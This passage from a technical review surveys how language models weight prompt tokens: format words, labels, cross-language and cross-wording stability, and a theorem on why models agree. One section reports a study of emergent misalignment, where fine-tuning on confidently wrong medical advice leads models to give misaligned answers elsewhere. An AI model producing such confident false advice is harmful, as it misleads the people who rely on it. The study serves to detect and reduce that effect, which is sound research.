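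Ranking tokens separately within each role tests whether models agree on individual tokens as well as on roles. The census ranked punctuation marks this way and found that models largely agree on which marks have the most influence.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that model families use different special tokens for the same roles, such as "user" and "tool". Researchers can therefore also compare chat-template markers by role.

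### Which word properties predict the shared profile?

Maiorca and colleagues tested how well simple properties of words predict the attention profile that models share. They used 550 English prose documents from the census and five groups of properties:

- position in the document
- surface form, such as length, capitalisation and whether the word is at the edge of a sentence
- frequency, both in general and within the corpus
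- predictability, meaning how surprising the word and the next token are and how uncertain the prediction is
- grammatical role, such as part of speech and the number of other words that depend on the word.

A linear formula using all five groups was fitted on some of the documents and tested on the rest. Its predictions correlated with the consensus profile at 0.52, while a single model's profile correlated with the consensus of the other models at 0.88.

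Grammatical role was the best predictor on its own, followed by surface form, predictability and frequency. When Maiorca and colleagues instead removed one group at a time from the full set, losing grammatical role or predictability worsened predictions the most, while losing surface form or frequency made little difference. Surface form therefore mostly repeats information from the other groups, perhaps because short words tend to be common function words. Position contributed nothing, but the researchers had already removed broad trends along the document, so position may still affect attention.

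Squaring the correlations suggests that the five groups account for roughly 27% of the variation in the consensus ranks, while one model's profile accounts for roughly 77%. The formula therefore misses most of what the models share. Some of what is missing may depend on meaning or on links between distant parts of a text, such as later references to a name. Some may come from combinations of the listed properties, because a linear formula can't represent, say, rarity that matters for nouns but not for verbs. Fitting a more flexible formula to the same properties would help separate these explanations.

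### How concentrated is influence?

In short prompts, one token often has far more influence than any other. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and a small model they trained on children's stories. For each prompt, they sampled many continuations and averaged each token's leave-one-out score over them.

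The table shows the three highest scores for three ordinary prompts. The first two are from the stories model and the third is from Pythia-1.4B.

| Prompt | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed. | Full stop, 17.82 | Bob, 1.07 | picture, 0.94 |
| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | Full stop, 14.80 | Tom, 7.65 | played, 2.13 |
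| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | Full stop, 4.00 | Construct, 2.04 | book, 1.74 |

Melamed and colleagues also studied optimised prompts, which are strings that an algorithm adjusts until they have nearly the same effect as an ordinary prompt. The optimised version of the sentence about Tom begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with a full stop, which scored 16.23. The next highest-scoring token, "Bee", scored 2.75. Influence was similarly concentrated in both kinds of prompt.

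The full stop probably scores so highly because the continuation begins right after it, with a new sentence. Without the full stop, the model is more likely to continue the old sentence, so the first word of the sampled continuation becomes very improbable. Melamed and colleagues also point to the strong effect of the final token. Leaving the first few words of each continuation out of the score would show how much the punctuation influences the rest.

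Punctuation was the most common category among the top-ranked tokens of optimised prompts in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Nouns were the most common at the other ranks, including low ones. This may only mean that the prompts contain many nouns, so it is weak evidence that nouns have more influence than other words.

If two models both rank the closing full stop first, their top-1 masks match perfectly without showing which words in the request matter.

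### Labels and format words

Much of the research on format words concerns in-context learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels hardly reduced accuracy. This suggested that models rely more on the format of the examples than on whether their labels are correct.

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced how information moves through such prompts in an older model, GPT2-XL. Wang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient to estimate how much each connection contributed to the answer. A prompt might contain one review labelled "Positive", another labelled "Negative" and a third without a label. In early layers, the important connections ran from the example reviews to their labels. In later layers, they ran from the labels to the position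 where the model answers.

They then blocked the labels from receiving information from the preceding text in GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J. Blocking this information in the first five layers changed the output considerably, but blocking it in the last five layers, or for random other words, had little effect.

A model's internal state at a label can hold information that the label's text doesn't contain. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B prompts such as "wkc->0, fezffgghijk->1, niaps->", where strings of six or more characters get a 1. The strongest connections ran from the example answers to the final arrow, although a 0 or 1 alone doesn't indicate length. The researchers then copied the model's internal states at the answer positions into a prompt whose examples had random answers. In one version of the task, accuracy reached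 66%, compared with 78% for the normal prompt and 50% for guessing. So a mask that highlights the "1" may reflect the string before it.

Bai and colleagues compared token roles directly in several models. They let each model process the whole prompt, then blocked attention from the new case to all tokens of one role in the solved examples. Labels such as "Business" always remained visible. The table gives average percentage accuracy over six classification tasks.

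| Model | Nothing blocked | Content words | Function words and punctuation | Format words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 48.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 57.3 |

Blocking attention to format words hurt performance by far the most in every model, even though content words greatly outnumber them. But content words still matter indirectly. Llama 33B's accuracy was 80.1% when Bai and colleagues only blocked attention to content words, but 70.4% when they deleted those words from the prompt. The model had evidently passed information from the content words to other positions before answering. A mask based on attention from the answer could therefore favour "Answer:", while one based on deletion would give more weight to the article.

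The newer Gemma 3 4B depends much less on format words than Llama 2 7B does. On three of the tasks, average accuracy with format words blocked was 24.9% for Llama and 81.4% for Gemma. Gemma still scored 80.4% when it could attend only to function words, punctuation and labels, so it seems to store the necessary information at several kinds of token position.

Models also differ in how much they rely on the meaning of format words. Replacing "Article:" and "Answer:" with the same random strings in every example reduced average accuracy by 5 points in OpenLlama 3B, 13 in Llama 33B and 59 in Llama 7B. Bai and colleagues didn't test the instruction at the top of the prompt, which they always kept because they considered it essential.

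### Newer tests across several models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested how misleading labels affect models' answers. In one task, six Pythia, Llama and Qwen models read descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and had to answer "dog" or "cat". The models preferred "dog" for 51% to 86% of new dog descriptions when the example labels in the prompt were balanced, but for at most 12% when all eight examples were labeled "cat".

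Liu then used a mixture of five nonsense labels, including "foo" and "vex". Four models gave these labels 42% to 67% of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the words in the label position as the list of permitted answers. This fits Min and colleagues' finding, because random labels still include all the correct options. However, "dog" would be an odd answer after eight nonsense labels, so its low probability isn't necessarily a mistake. The models were also fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

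A single format word can also change how a model uses the text that follows it. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) added a wrong answer to each of 500 ten-option questions and varied only the word in front of it. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose that wrong answer.

| Model | No format word | "Instruction:" | "Example:" |
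|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 95.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.6 | 74.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.4 | 85.4 | 32.0 |

"Example:" made all four models far less likely to choose the inserted wrong answer. Qwen answered 58% of the questions wrongly without the added text. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would have chosen the inserted one about 6% of the time anyway, so "Example:" removed nearly all of the suggestion's effect.

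The format words "Instruction" and "Example" have the same role but opposite effects. In a mask explaining the wrong answer, "Instruction" should get a positive score and "Example" a negative one. Unsigned scores, such as gradient norms and attention weights, would not show this difference.

The models agreed less on the full ranking of format words, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.59. Llama-3-8B adopted the wrong answer most often after "Zorple:", an invented word, so adoption can be high even after a word with no clear meaning. Adoption fell to nearly zero on maths problems that require several steps. The influence of a format word therefore also depends on whether the model can simply copy the text after it.

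### Certainty and medical words in training data

Llama and Qwen also show similar preferences for certain kinds of words in fine-tuning data. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow, flawed data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Their data paired medical questions with fluent but wrong advice. They scored the tokens in these responses, not prompt positions, by how much fine-tuning raised each token's probability:

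s = log p(token | preceding text, after fine-tuning) − log p(token | preceding text, before)

The top 5% of tokens held 32% of the total positive score in Llama and 31% in Qwen. Among the top 1%, words expressing certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", had 2.4 times their usual share in Llama and 2.6 times in Qwen. Medical words were under-represented by a factor of 6.6 in Llama and 5.1 in Qwen. Results for individual words were also similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.72.

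Rare words could produce this pattern, because fine-tuning can raise the probability of an unexpected word more than that of a word that was already likely. The scores did correlate at 0.68 with how surprising each token was to the original Llama model. Masud and Parvez therefore divided the tokens into five groups by surprise and computed, within each group,

enrichment = share of certainty words in the top 1% / share of certainty words in the whole group

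A value above 1 means that certainty words are over-represented among tokens of similar surprise. The median was 1.86 in Llama and 1.10 in Qwen. When the researchers also subtracted each response's average score, the medians fell to 1.49 and 0.77. Rarity therefore explains most of the pattern in Qwen but not in Llama, so certainty words may carry influence in the two models for different reasons.

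Masud and Parvez then tested whether the high-scoring tokens affect behaviour. They fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models while masking 40% of the response tokens. Masked tokens here stayed in the text but did not count towards the training loss. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to non-medical questions.

| Tokens masked | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 4.5 |
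| Random 40% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Top-scoring 40% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Masking the top-scoring tokens nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, but the experiment doesn't show that certainty words caused them. Those words make up only about 5% of the response tokens, so most of the masked tokens must have been something else. The top-scoring tokens also tend to be more surprising than random ones, so masking them removes more of the training signal. Each result comes from a single training run. A more direct test would mask only the certainty words in one run and other, equally surprising words in another.

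## Do influence patterns hold across datasets, languages and wordings?

Some broad patterns hold across different texts. For example, instructions have a strong influence compared with the text they apply to. Finer results are much less stable. A scoring method that finds useful words in film reviews sometimes does no better than chance on news articles, even in the same model.

Token positions in different texts do not correspond, so researchers cannot test whether influence patterns hold by matching masks token by token. How the texts are related determines what they can compare instead.

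- For unrelated texts, they can compare the share of influence each token role receives, how concentrated the scores are, or how well the masks do on removal tests.
- For translations, they can match words that have the same meaning.
- For reworded prompts, they can match the words that both versions contain.

Concentration is the hardest of these to compare, because the top token of a ten-word prompt usually has a larger share of the score than the top token of a long report.

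### From one dataset to another

In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) scored every prompt token by its gradient norm on five datasets. They separated the input, such as a sentence to classify, from the instruction and format words around it. The table shows the average score of an instruction or format token divided by that of an input token, for GPT-JT-6B. The second wording presents the input as something Bob said and asks for Bob's opinion.

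| Dataset | Plain question | "In Bob's opinion" |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar judgements | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Commonsense questions | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Inference (RTE) | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Film-review sentences | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Instruction and format tokens scored higher on every dataset, by a ratio that depended more on the dataset than on the wording. These scores are averages per token, so a long input could still account for most of the total score.

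Lu and colleagues also found that answers changed less often when the input was altered if the gap between the two averages was larger, with a correlation of −0.76. But some of their prompts gave away the answer. Without those prompts, the correlation was −0.57 and no longer statistically significant.

*ICE* compares datasets through a removal test. It covers seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, with 500 texts from each. The software keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removes the others, and calculates how much of the original prediction survives:

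retained signal = (s(kept tokens) − s(no text)) / (s(full text) − s(no text))

Here s is the model's score for its original answer. In one example, that answer is "positive", and s is 0.78 for the full text, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.50 for an empty text, and 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive". The retained signal is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 0.79. The software then repeats the test with 50 random sets of the same size. The mask beats 46 of them, a win rate of 92%, while a useless mask would win about half the time.

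The second version of the test replaces the unmarked tokens instead of deleting them. The replacements come from other texts in the dataset, after a filter removes words that indicate a label. The example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores only 0.61. With the same mask, the retained signal falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

The next table gives win rates for attention masks in per cent, first with deletion and then with replacement.

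| Model | Review sentences | Full reviews | Inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
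| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Only Qwen's masks clearly beat random ones on all four datasets with both versions of the test. Mistral's and DeepSeek's were very good on full reviews but close to chance or worse on news. A scoring method that works on one dataset therefore may not work on another, even with the same model.

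*ICE* requires a win rate of at least 55% for positive evidence. Switching between deletion and replacement moves 5 of the 28 results across that threshold. The largest change is for Llama 3.2 on inference, where the win rate of attention masks falls from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. Gradient masks for the same model and task stay at about 83% with both, so attention looks slightly better than gradients with deletion but far worse with replacement.

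Deletion leaves fragments, and replacement may add words that point to another answer, so neither version is clearly right. *ICE* recommends reporting both and treating the difference between their results as uncertainty. Agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone, but both leave the model with only a fifth of the original tokens, which could cause the same error in each.

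### From one language to another

Translations allow a closer comparison, because most words have a counterpart. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at this in *Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?* They fine-tuned mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three multilingual models that fill in missing words, on English examples of inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. They then computed integrated gradients for each text and its translation.

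They then scaled each text's scores to add up to 1 and placed the words of both languages in a shared embedding space. The consistency score is

C = max Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ × sim(i, j)

where sim is the similarity between word i of one text and word j of the other, and fᵢⱼ is the amount of attribution matched between them. No word can match more attribution than it has, and the software looks for the matching with the highest total.

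Between English and other languages, C ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 for inference, from 0.26 to 0.47 for paraphrases and from 0.23 to 0.42 for questions. The highest C for any two languages was 0.60, between French and Spanish. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models give different importance to words with the same meaning.

Low scores alone don't support that conclusion, because C also depends on the embeddings. Suppose a model gives 70% of the attribution to "good" and 30% to "film", and the same shares to their Spanish translations. If each word's similarity is 0.4 to its own translation and 0 to the other, C is only 0.4, although the masks match perfectly.

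The results suggest that this happened. All five model versions scored between 0.19 and 0.21 for English and Arabic on inference, and between 0.33 and 0.35 for English and Spanish. Such similar scores would be surprising if C mainly measured what each model had learned. Repeating the calculation with equal attribution for every word would show how much of the score comes from the embeddings.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, avoided this problem with a program that links each word to its translation. When "8pm" was linked to the German "20 Uhr", for example, they added the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compared the sum with the score of "8pm". They tested mBERT and XLM-R on natural language inference, and averaged the Spearman correlations between the English scores and those for Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

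| Scoring method | Correlation with the translation |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input, length of the vector | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, length of the vector | 0.61 |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, average of the entries | 0.19 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.15 |
| Gradient × input, average of the entries | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.04 |

The first and seventh rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each word's gradient vector into one score. One takes the vector's length, which ignores signs, and the other takes the average of its entries, which lets positive and negative values cancel. Depending on that choice, the same models appear to use almost the same words in every language or quite unrelated ones.

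Zaman and Belinkov treat a high correlation as a sign of faithfulness, but a method that always favoured rare words would also be consistent across translations.

Averaged over all the methods, the correlations were 0.36 to 0.41 for these four languages but 0.14 for Thai, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.27 for Swahili. The models were also less accurate in those three languages, at 58% to 63% compared with 73% to 77% in the other four. They probably changed their answers more often when the text was translated into those three, so part of the drop in correlation may reflect a real change in behaviour.

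*ICE* extends its removal test to six languages, using sentiment data written in each language. Win rates for attention range from 12.0% (DeepSeek with replacement) to 82.7% (Qwen with deletion). Both extremes are for German, so the range is weak evidence of differences between languages. This table summarises the deletion results across models.

| Language | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
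| French | 55 | 15.8 | 80.8 |
| German | 54 | 39.1 | 82.7 |
| Hindi | 56 | 44.6 | 65.4 |
| Chinese | 56 | 49.1 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 60 | 29.7 | 79.3 |
| Arabic | 60 | 37.1 | 72.6 |

The language averages differ by only about six points, while models differ by up to 65 points within a language. No model has the highest result in every language. Llama 3.1 has the highest for French but the lowest for German.

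The datasets also differ in content. For example, the German texts are customer feedback from social media, and the Arabic ones are tweets. To separate language from content, *ICE* machine-translates 200 English film-review sentences into French and German. GPT-2's win rate was 15.8% for French and 52.4% for German on the native texts, but 37.6% and 34.1% on the translations, so the large advantage for German disappeared. GPT-2 had scored 60.6% on English review sentences, so language does seem to matter for this model, which learned mostly from English. Translation errors could also have lowered its results.

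The lowest French figure, GPT-2's 15.8%, is doubtful. *ICE* reports a margin of error of about five points for it, but a separate test of mask sizes gave 49.0% for the same model and language with the same share of tokens kept.

### Is tokenization the cause?

Tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces than others, which could spread a word's score over fragments and weaken the mask. If this were the main cause, win rates would fall as the number of tokens rises. The next table compares them for three models in *ICE*. "Tokens" means tokens per character relative to English, and the win rates are for attention with deletion.

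| Language | GPT-2 tokens | GPT-2 win rate | Llama 3.1 tokens | Llama 3.1 win rate | Mistral tokens | Mistral win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.8× | 15.8 | 1.3× | 80.8 | 1.4× | 53.5 |
| German | 2.0× | 49.1 | 1.4× | 39.1 | 1.5× | 65.6 |
| Hindi | 8.1× | 65.4 | 2.5× | 44.6 | 5.0× | 53.1 |
| Chinese | 10.7× | 57.5 | 4.2× | 49.1 | 5.7× | 60.2 |

The three models show no common trend, and GPT-2 does best on the two languages that it splits most. Tokenization may still have an effect that differences between the datasets hide.

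Zhao and Aletras (2024) give tokenization a larger role in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. They compared mBERT and XLM-R with single-language models in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They divided each mask's result by the result for random scores, so values above 1 are better than random. In a necessity test on French, a French-only version of RoBERTa scored 1.51, while its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R, scored 1.06. The French-only version of BERT scored 1.06, lower than mBERT's 1.26.

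Zhao and Aletras found larger gaps where one tokenizer split words more aggressively, and suggest this as a likely cause, but the models also differ in size and training data. The gaps nearly vanished in a gentler test that alters each token in proportion to its score instead of removing it completely, so the conclusion again depends on how tokens are removed.

### From one wording to another

A small change to a prompt's format leaves the question intact, so researchers can compare the influence of the same words across formats. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 50 open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They put multiple-choice questions into five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

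Instead of scoring single words, they measured interactions, which are effects that a group of words has only in combination. In "He is a green hand", for example, the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. The interaction of a group S is

I(S) = Σ over groups T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where v(T) is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only the words in T, with a mask token in place of the others. For two words, this is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). Qin and colleagues also count a second type of interaction, in which any one word of the group is enough.

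In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model switch from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Each change is measured as the difference between an interaction's values under two templates, divided by the average size of those values. A model's score is the average of these measurements over the larger interactions, the pairs of templates and the questions, and lies between 0 and 2. An interaction that doubles contributes 0.67, and one that changes sign contributes 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the steadiest model's interactions changed a great deal.

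When the answer changed between templates, about half of the interactions reversed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. When the answer stayed the same, most interactions were still unstable (60% to 80% in the examples that Qin and colleagues show).

Interactions were more stable in larger models, instruction-tuned models and models that are not mixtures of experts. Adding a solved example to the prompt also made them more stable. All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among only a few words, which were already the most stable. The conclusions held for open-ended tasks and for prompts with paraphrased or reordered instructions.

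A mask can be stable even when the interactions are unstable. Shapley values divide each interaction of the first type equally among its words, so changes in different interactions can cancel out. The following numbers are invented.

| | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of "lay" alone | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Effect of "eggs" alone | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.6 | −0.2 |
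| Total effect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three effects count as unstable even though the Shapley values are identical. The study therefore shows that models combine words differently under different templates, but not how much a word-level mask would change.

The level of instability is also uncertain because the measure is relative, so a small interaction counts as much as a large one. The mask tokens may distort the results too. In *ICE*, a placeholder of this kind cut the win rate of GPT-2's attention masks from about 60% to 13%.

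*ICE* also gives some direct evidence on masks. GPT-2's attention win rate ranged from 43% to 73% across five wordings of the same instruction for classifying review sentences. Accurate answers did not guarantee good or stable masks. The highest win rate came from a prompt with which the model was only 52% accurate, barely better than guessing. Two other prompts with similar accuracy, 72% and 74%, had win rates of 47% and 60%.

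An earlier experiment suggested that asking for reasoning makes masks steadier. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared prompts whose examples gave only answers with prompts whose examples gave an explanation before each answer. They marked the relevant words in 50 questions from each of four datasets and computed gradient scores for three models with up to 6 billion parameters.

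With explanations, the relevant words received lower scores, but the scores varied less when Wu and colleagues reworded the questions or generated the answer again. One exception was GPT-Neo on questions about coin flips. Lower scores leave less room for variation, which may explain part of the effect. Dividing the variation by the average score would correct for this. Despite its steadier scores, the largest model solved only two of the 50 maths problems with explanations, and one without.

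### Has the behaviour changed, or only the mask?

If a new wording changes the model's answer, the masks that explain the two answers should differ. The comparison of interactions avoids this by always measuring the log-odds of the correct option, whichever option the model chooses, so any change reflects how the words affect the same output.

A mask that changes while the answer stays the same is harder to interpret. The scoring method may be noisy, which repeated runs on the same wording would reveal. If it isn't, the model may have relied on different words to reach the same answer, or the scores may have changed even though the model still relies on the same words.

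Removing words under both wordings can show whether the model's dependence on them has changed or only the mask has. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "moving", and the mask marks "superb" when the prompt ends with "Sentiment:" but "moving" when it ends with "SENTIMENT:". A researcher would remove each word under each wording and measure the log-probability of "positive". If removing "superb" lowers it by 1.5 under the first wording and by 0.1 under the second, the model's dependence on that word has changed. If removing each word lowers it by the same amount under both wordings, only the mask has changed. If neither removal has much effect, the researcher should also remove both words together, in case either word alone is enough to support the prediction.

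## Why do separately trained models agree, and where can they diverge?

Separately trained models probably agree on which tokens matter because they learn to make similar predictions. If two smooth functions have nearly the same values around a point, their outputs must also change similarly when the input changes slightly, and marginal influence measures these changes. Models can diverge when two words carry the same information, because ordinary text then gives no evidence about which word to use.

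### The theorem

Maiorca and colleagues proved a version of the first claim. Take a text and move the embedding of one token by a distance r in any direction. Suppose that, for every such move shorter than some radius R, the two models' logits at that position and all later ones stay within a distance δ of each other. Then, under three further assumptions, the models' marginal influence profiles j and j′ satisfy

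Σₛ |j(s) − j′(s)| ≤ ε

The limit ε does not depend on the length of the text, and it shrinks as the models become smoother and δ becomes smaller. Each profile adds up to 1, so the sum can never exceed 2, and the limit is informative only if ε is less than 2.

Maiorca and colleagues call this near-identifiability, a term they take from *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026). In that paper, a model's internal representations are identifiable if training always leads to the same ones, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. The theorem is a similar result about influence profiles, which need no transformation.

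### From close outputs to close derivatives

Two functions can have close outputs but different slopes. For example, f(x) = 0 and g(x) = 0.01 sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes at x = 0 are 0 and 1. This is possible only because g curves sharply, and the theorem's smoothness assumption limits such curvature.

The argument is simplest for models that have one input, one output, and a slope that changes by at most M per unit of distance.

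1. When the input moves by r, each model's output changes by r times its slope, with an error of at most Mr²/2.
2. The two outputs differ by at most δ before the move and at most δ after it, so the two changes differ by at most 2δ.
3. Therefore r × |difference in slopes| ≤ 2δ + Mr².
4. Dividing by r gives |difference in slopes| ≤ 2δ/r + Mr.

This holds for every r below R. If r = √(2δ/M) is below R, it gives the lowest limit, 2√(2Mδ). With δ = 0.01 and M = 0.5, the best r is 0.2 and the slopes can differ by at most 0.2. For the sine function, M is 100 and the limit is about 2.8, so the actual difference of 1 is within it. Because the limit depends on the square root of the logit gap δ, halving the limit requires reducing the gap to a quarter.

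For a language model, the proof applies the same steps to every direction in which an embedding can move. This bounds the difference between the two models' derivatives for each pair of input and output positions. Combining these bounds into one for the whole profile requires two more assumptions.

| Assumption | Purpose in the proof | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness: moving an embedding by r changes the derivatives by at most Mr | Turns close outputs into close derivatives | Derivatives changed by roughly the same proportion as the embedding, and by less in larger models |
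| Dependence on the latest token: every prediction depends on the last token read by at least a fixed amount | Keeps the total influence away from zero | The latest token held a median of 22% to 48% of a prediction's dependence, depending on the model |
| Decay with distance: the combined influence of tokens at least k positions back falls to zero as k grows, at a rate that does not depend on text length | Stops small errors from adding up over a long text | A token's influence fell as a power of its distance, with an exponent of one half to two thirds |

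The second assumption matters because marginal influence is a share of a total. If the total were almost zero, tiny differences between the models would become large differences in their shares.

The third matters because a text of 2,000 tokens has about two million pairs of positions. The proof treats the latest k tokens and all earlier ones separately:

ε = (2/√c) × (kη + 2ψ(k))

Here η is the upper bound on the difference in slopes, c comes from the second assumption, and ψ(k) is the maximum combined influence of all tokens at least k positions back. The first term is the sum of k small errors. The second term counts the full influence of distant tokens in both models, without assuming that the models agree about them. The proof then uses the k that makes ε smallest.

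The measured decay looks too slow for this assumption to hold in texts of unlimited length. Suppose influence falls with the square root of distance, so that a token 100 positions back has a tenth of the influence of the previous token. The nearest 100 tokens then account for about 30% of the influence of all earlier tokens in a 1,000-token text, but only 9% in a 10,000-token text. The distant tokens' combined share keeps growing with text length instead of staying below a fixed ψ(k). Maiorca and colleagues note that a proof based on squared effects would not need this assumption.

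### What the bound does not cover

Maiorca and colleagues did not calculate ε for any pair of models. The theorem requires limits that hold for every text and every small move, but their measurements cover only samples. So nobody knows whether the guaranteed limit for two real models is close to 0 or is 2, which would be uninformative.

The theorem also treats both models as functions of the same embeddings and compares their logits entry by entry. But each model learns its own embeddings, and models from different labs usually have different vocabularies. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover most pairs in the census of 67 models.

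A small ε would not guarantee similar rankings either. In a 1,000-token text, the average token's share is 0.001. An ε of 0.1 would allow one token's share to differ between the models by 0.05, which is 50 times the average, and would allow most minor tokens to change order.

The step from outputs to derivatives applies to each output position separately, so it also covers gradient scores for a single answer. But it limits only the absolute error, so if most words have little effect on that answer, a small error can still reorder them. This would fit the lower agreement that researchers find for single answers. Removing a word is a large change and the theorem covers only small ones, so it doesn't apply to leave-one-out scores.

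### Why attention approximates influence

Most of the evidence for agreement concerns attention, which the theorem does not mention. The connection between the two is clearest in a single attention layer whose attention weights stay fixed. Head h adds to position t the sum

Σₛ A(t, s, h) Wₕ xₛ

where xₛ is the embedding of token s, A is the attention weight and Wₕ is the matrix that the head applies to each embedding. The derivative of this sum with respect to xₛ is A(t, s, h) Wₕ. Multiplying that derivative by xₛ gives a vector of length A(t, s, h) × ‖Wₕxₛ‖, which is the attention weight times the length of the vector that the head passes on. Marginal attention adds up exactly these products. Apart from scaling, the two scores are

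marginal attention: Σₜ Σₕ ‖A(t, s, h) Wₕ xₛ‖

marginal influence: Σₜ ‖Σₕ A(t, s, h) Wₕ‖

Attention measures the effect only along the direction of the embedding itself, while influence covers all directions. This makes little difference if the embeddings have similar lengths and no head responds unusually strongly to particular embeddings.

Attention also sums the lengths of the heads' effects instead of adding the effects as vectors first, so it doesn't account for cancellation. If two heads add the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4), their lengths sum to 7, while the combined vector has length 5. If they add (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the lengths sum to 6, but the combined vector is zero.

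Maiorca and colleagues checked for cancellation in four small trained models. The combined effect was at most 17% below what perpendicular heads would produce, so heads rarely oppose each other as in the second example. Token rankings with and without cancellation were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98.

Cancellation therefore cannot explain why attention and influence correlate at only 0.64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only transformer for which the researchers estimated the full marginal influence. The correlation falls to 0.53 without the vector lengths, so the lengths bring attention closer to influence, even though they hardly affect how well models agree with each other.

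Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the one-layer derivation leaves out, such as the layers between attention steps and the many routes through a deep model. A token can affect position t directly, or indirectly through an intermediate token that position t attends to. Adding up attention over all layers counts only the direct routes.

Maiorca and colleagues give two reasons why the indirect routes may do little harm. First, if these routes spread evenly over the tokens, they leave the ranking unchanged. They can't spread exactly evenly, because more positions can attend to an early token than to a late one, but the resulting error probably changes steadily along the text, and the paper's comparison removes such trends. Second, if successive heads respond to unrelated directions, indirect effects should be weaker, by a factor of about four in a model with 16 heads per layer,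 though this condition fails for trained heads that work together.

The correlation of 0.64 between attention and influence leaves much of the models' agreement on attention unexplained. If two models had identical influence profiles but their attention was otherwise unrelated, their attention profiles would correlate at about 0.64² ≈ 0.41, well below the 0.76 in the census. Either the models also share the ways in which attention departs from influence, or noise in the influence estimates makes the measured correlation much lower than the true one. The true correlation would have to be about 0.87 for influence alone to account for the 0.76.

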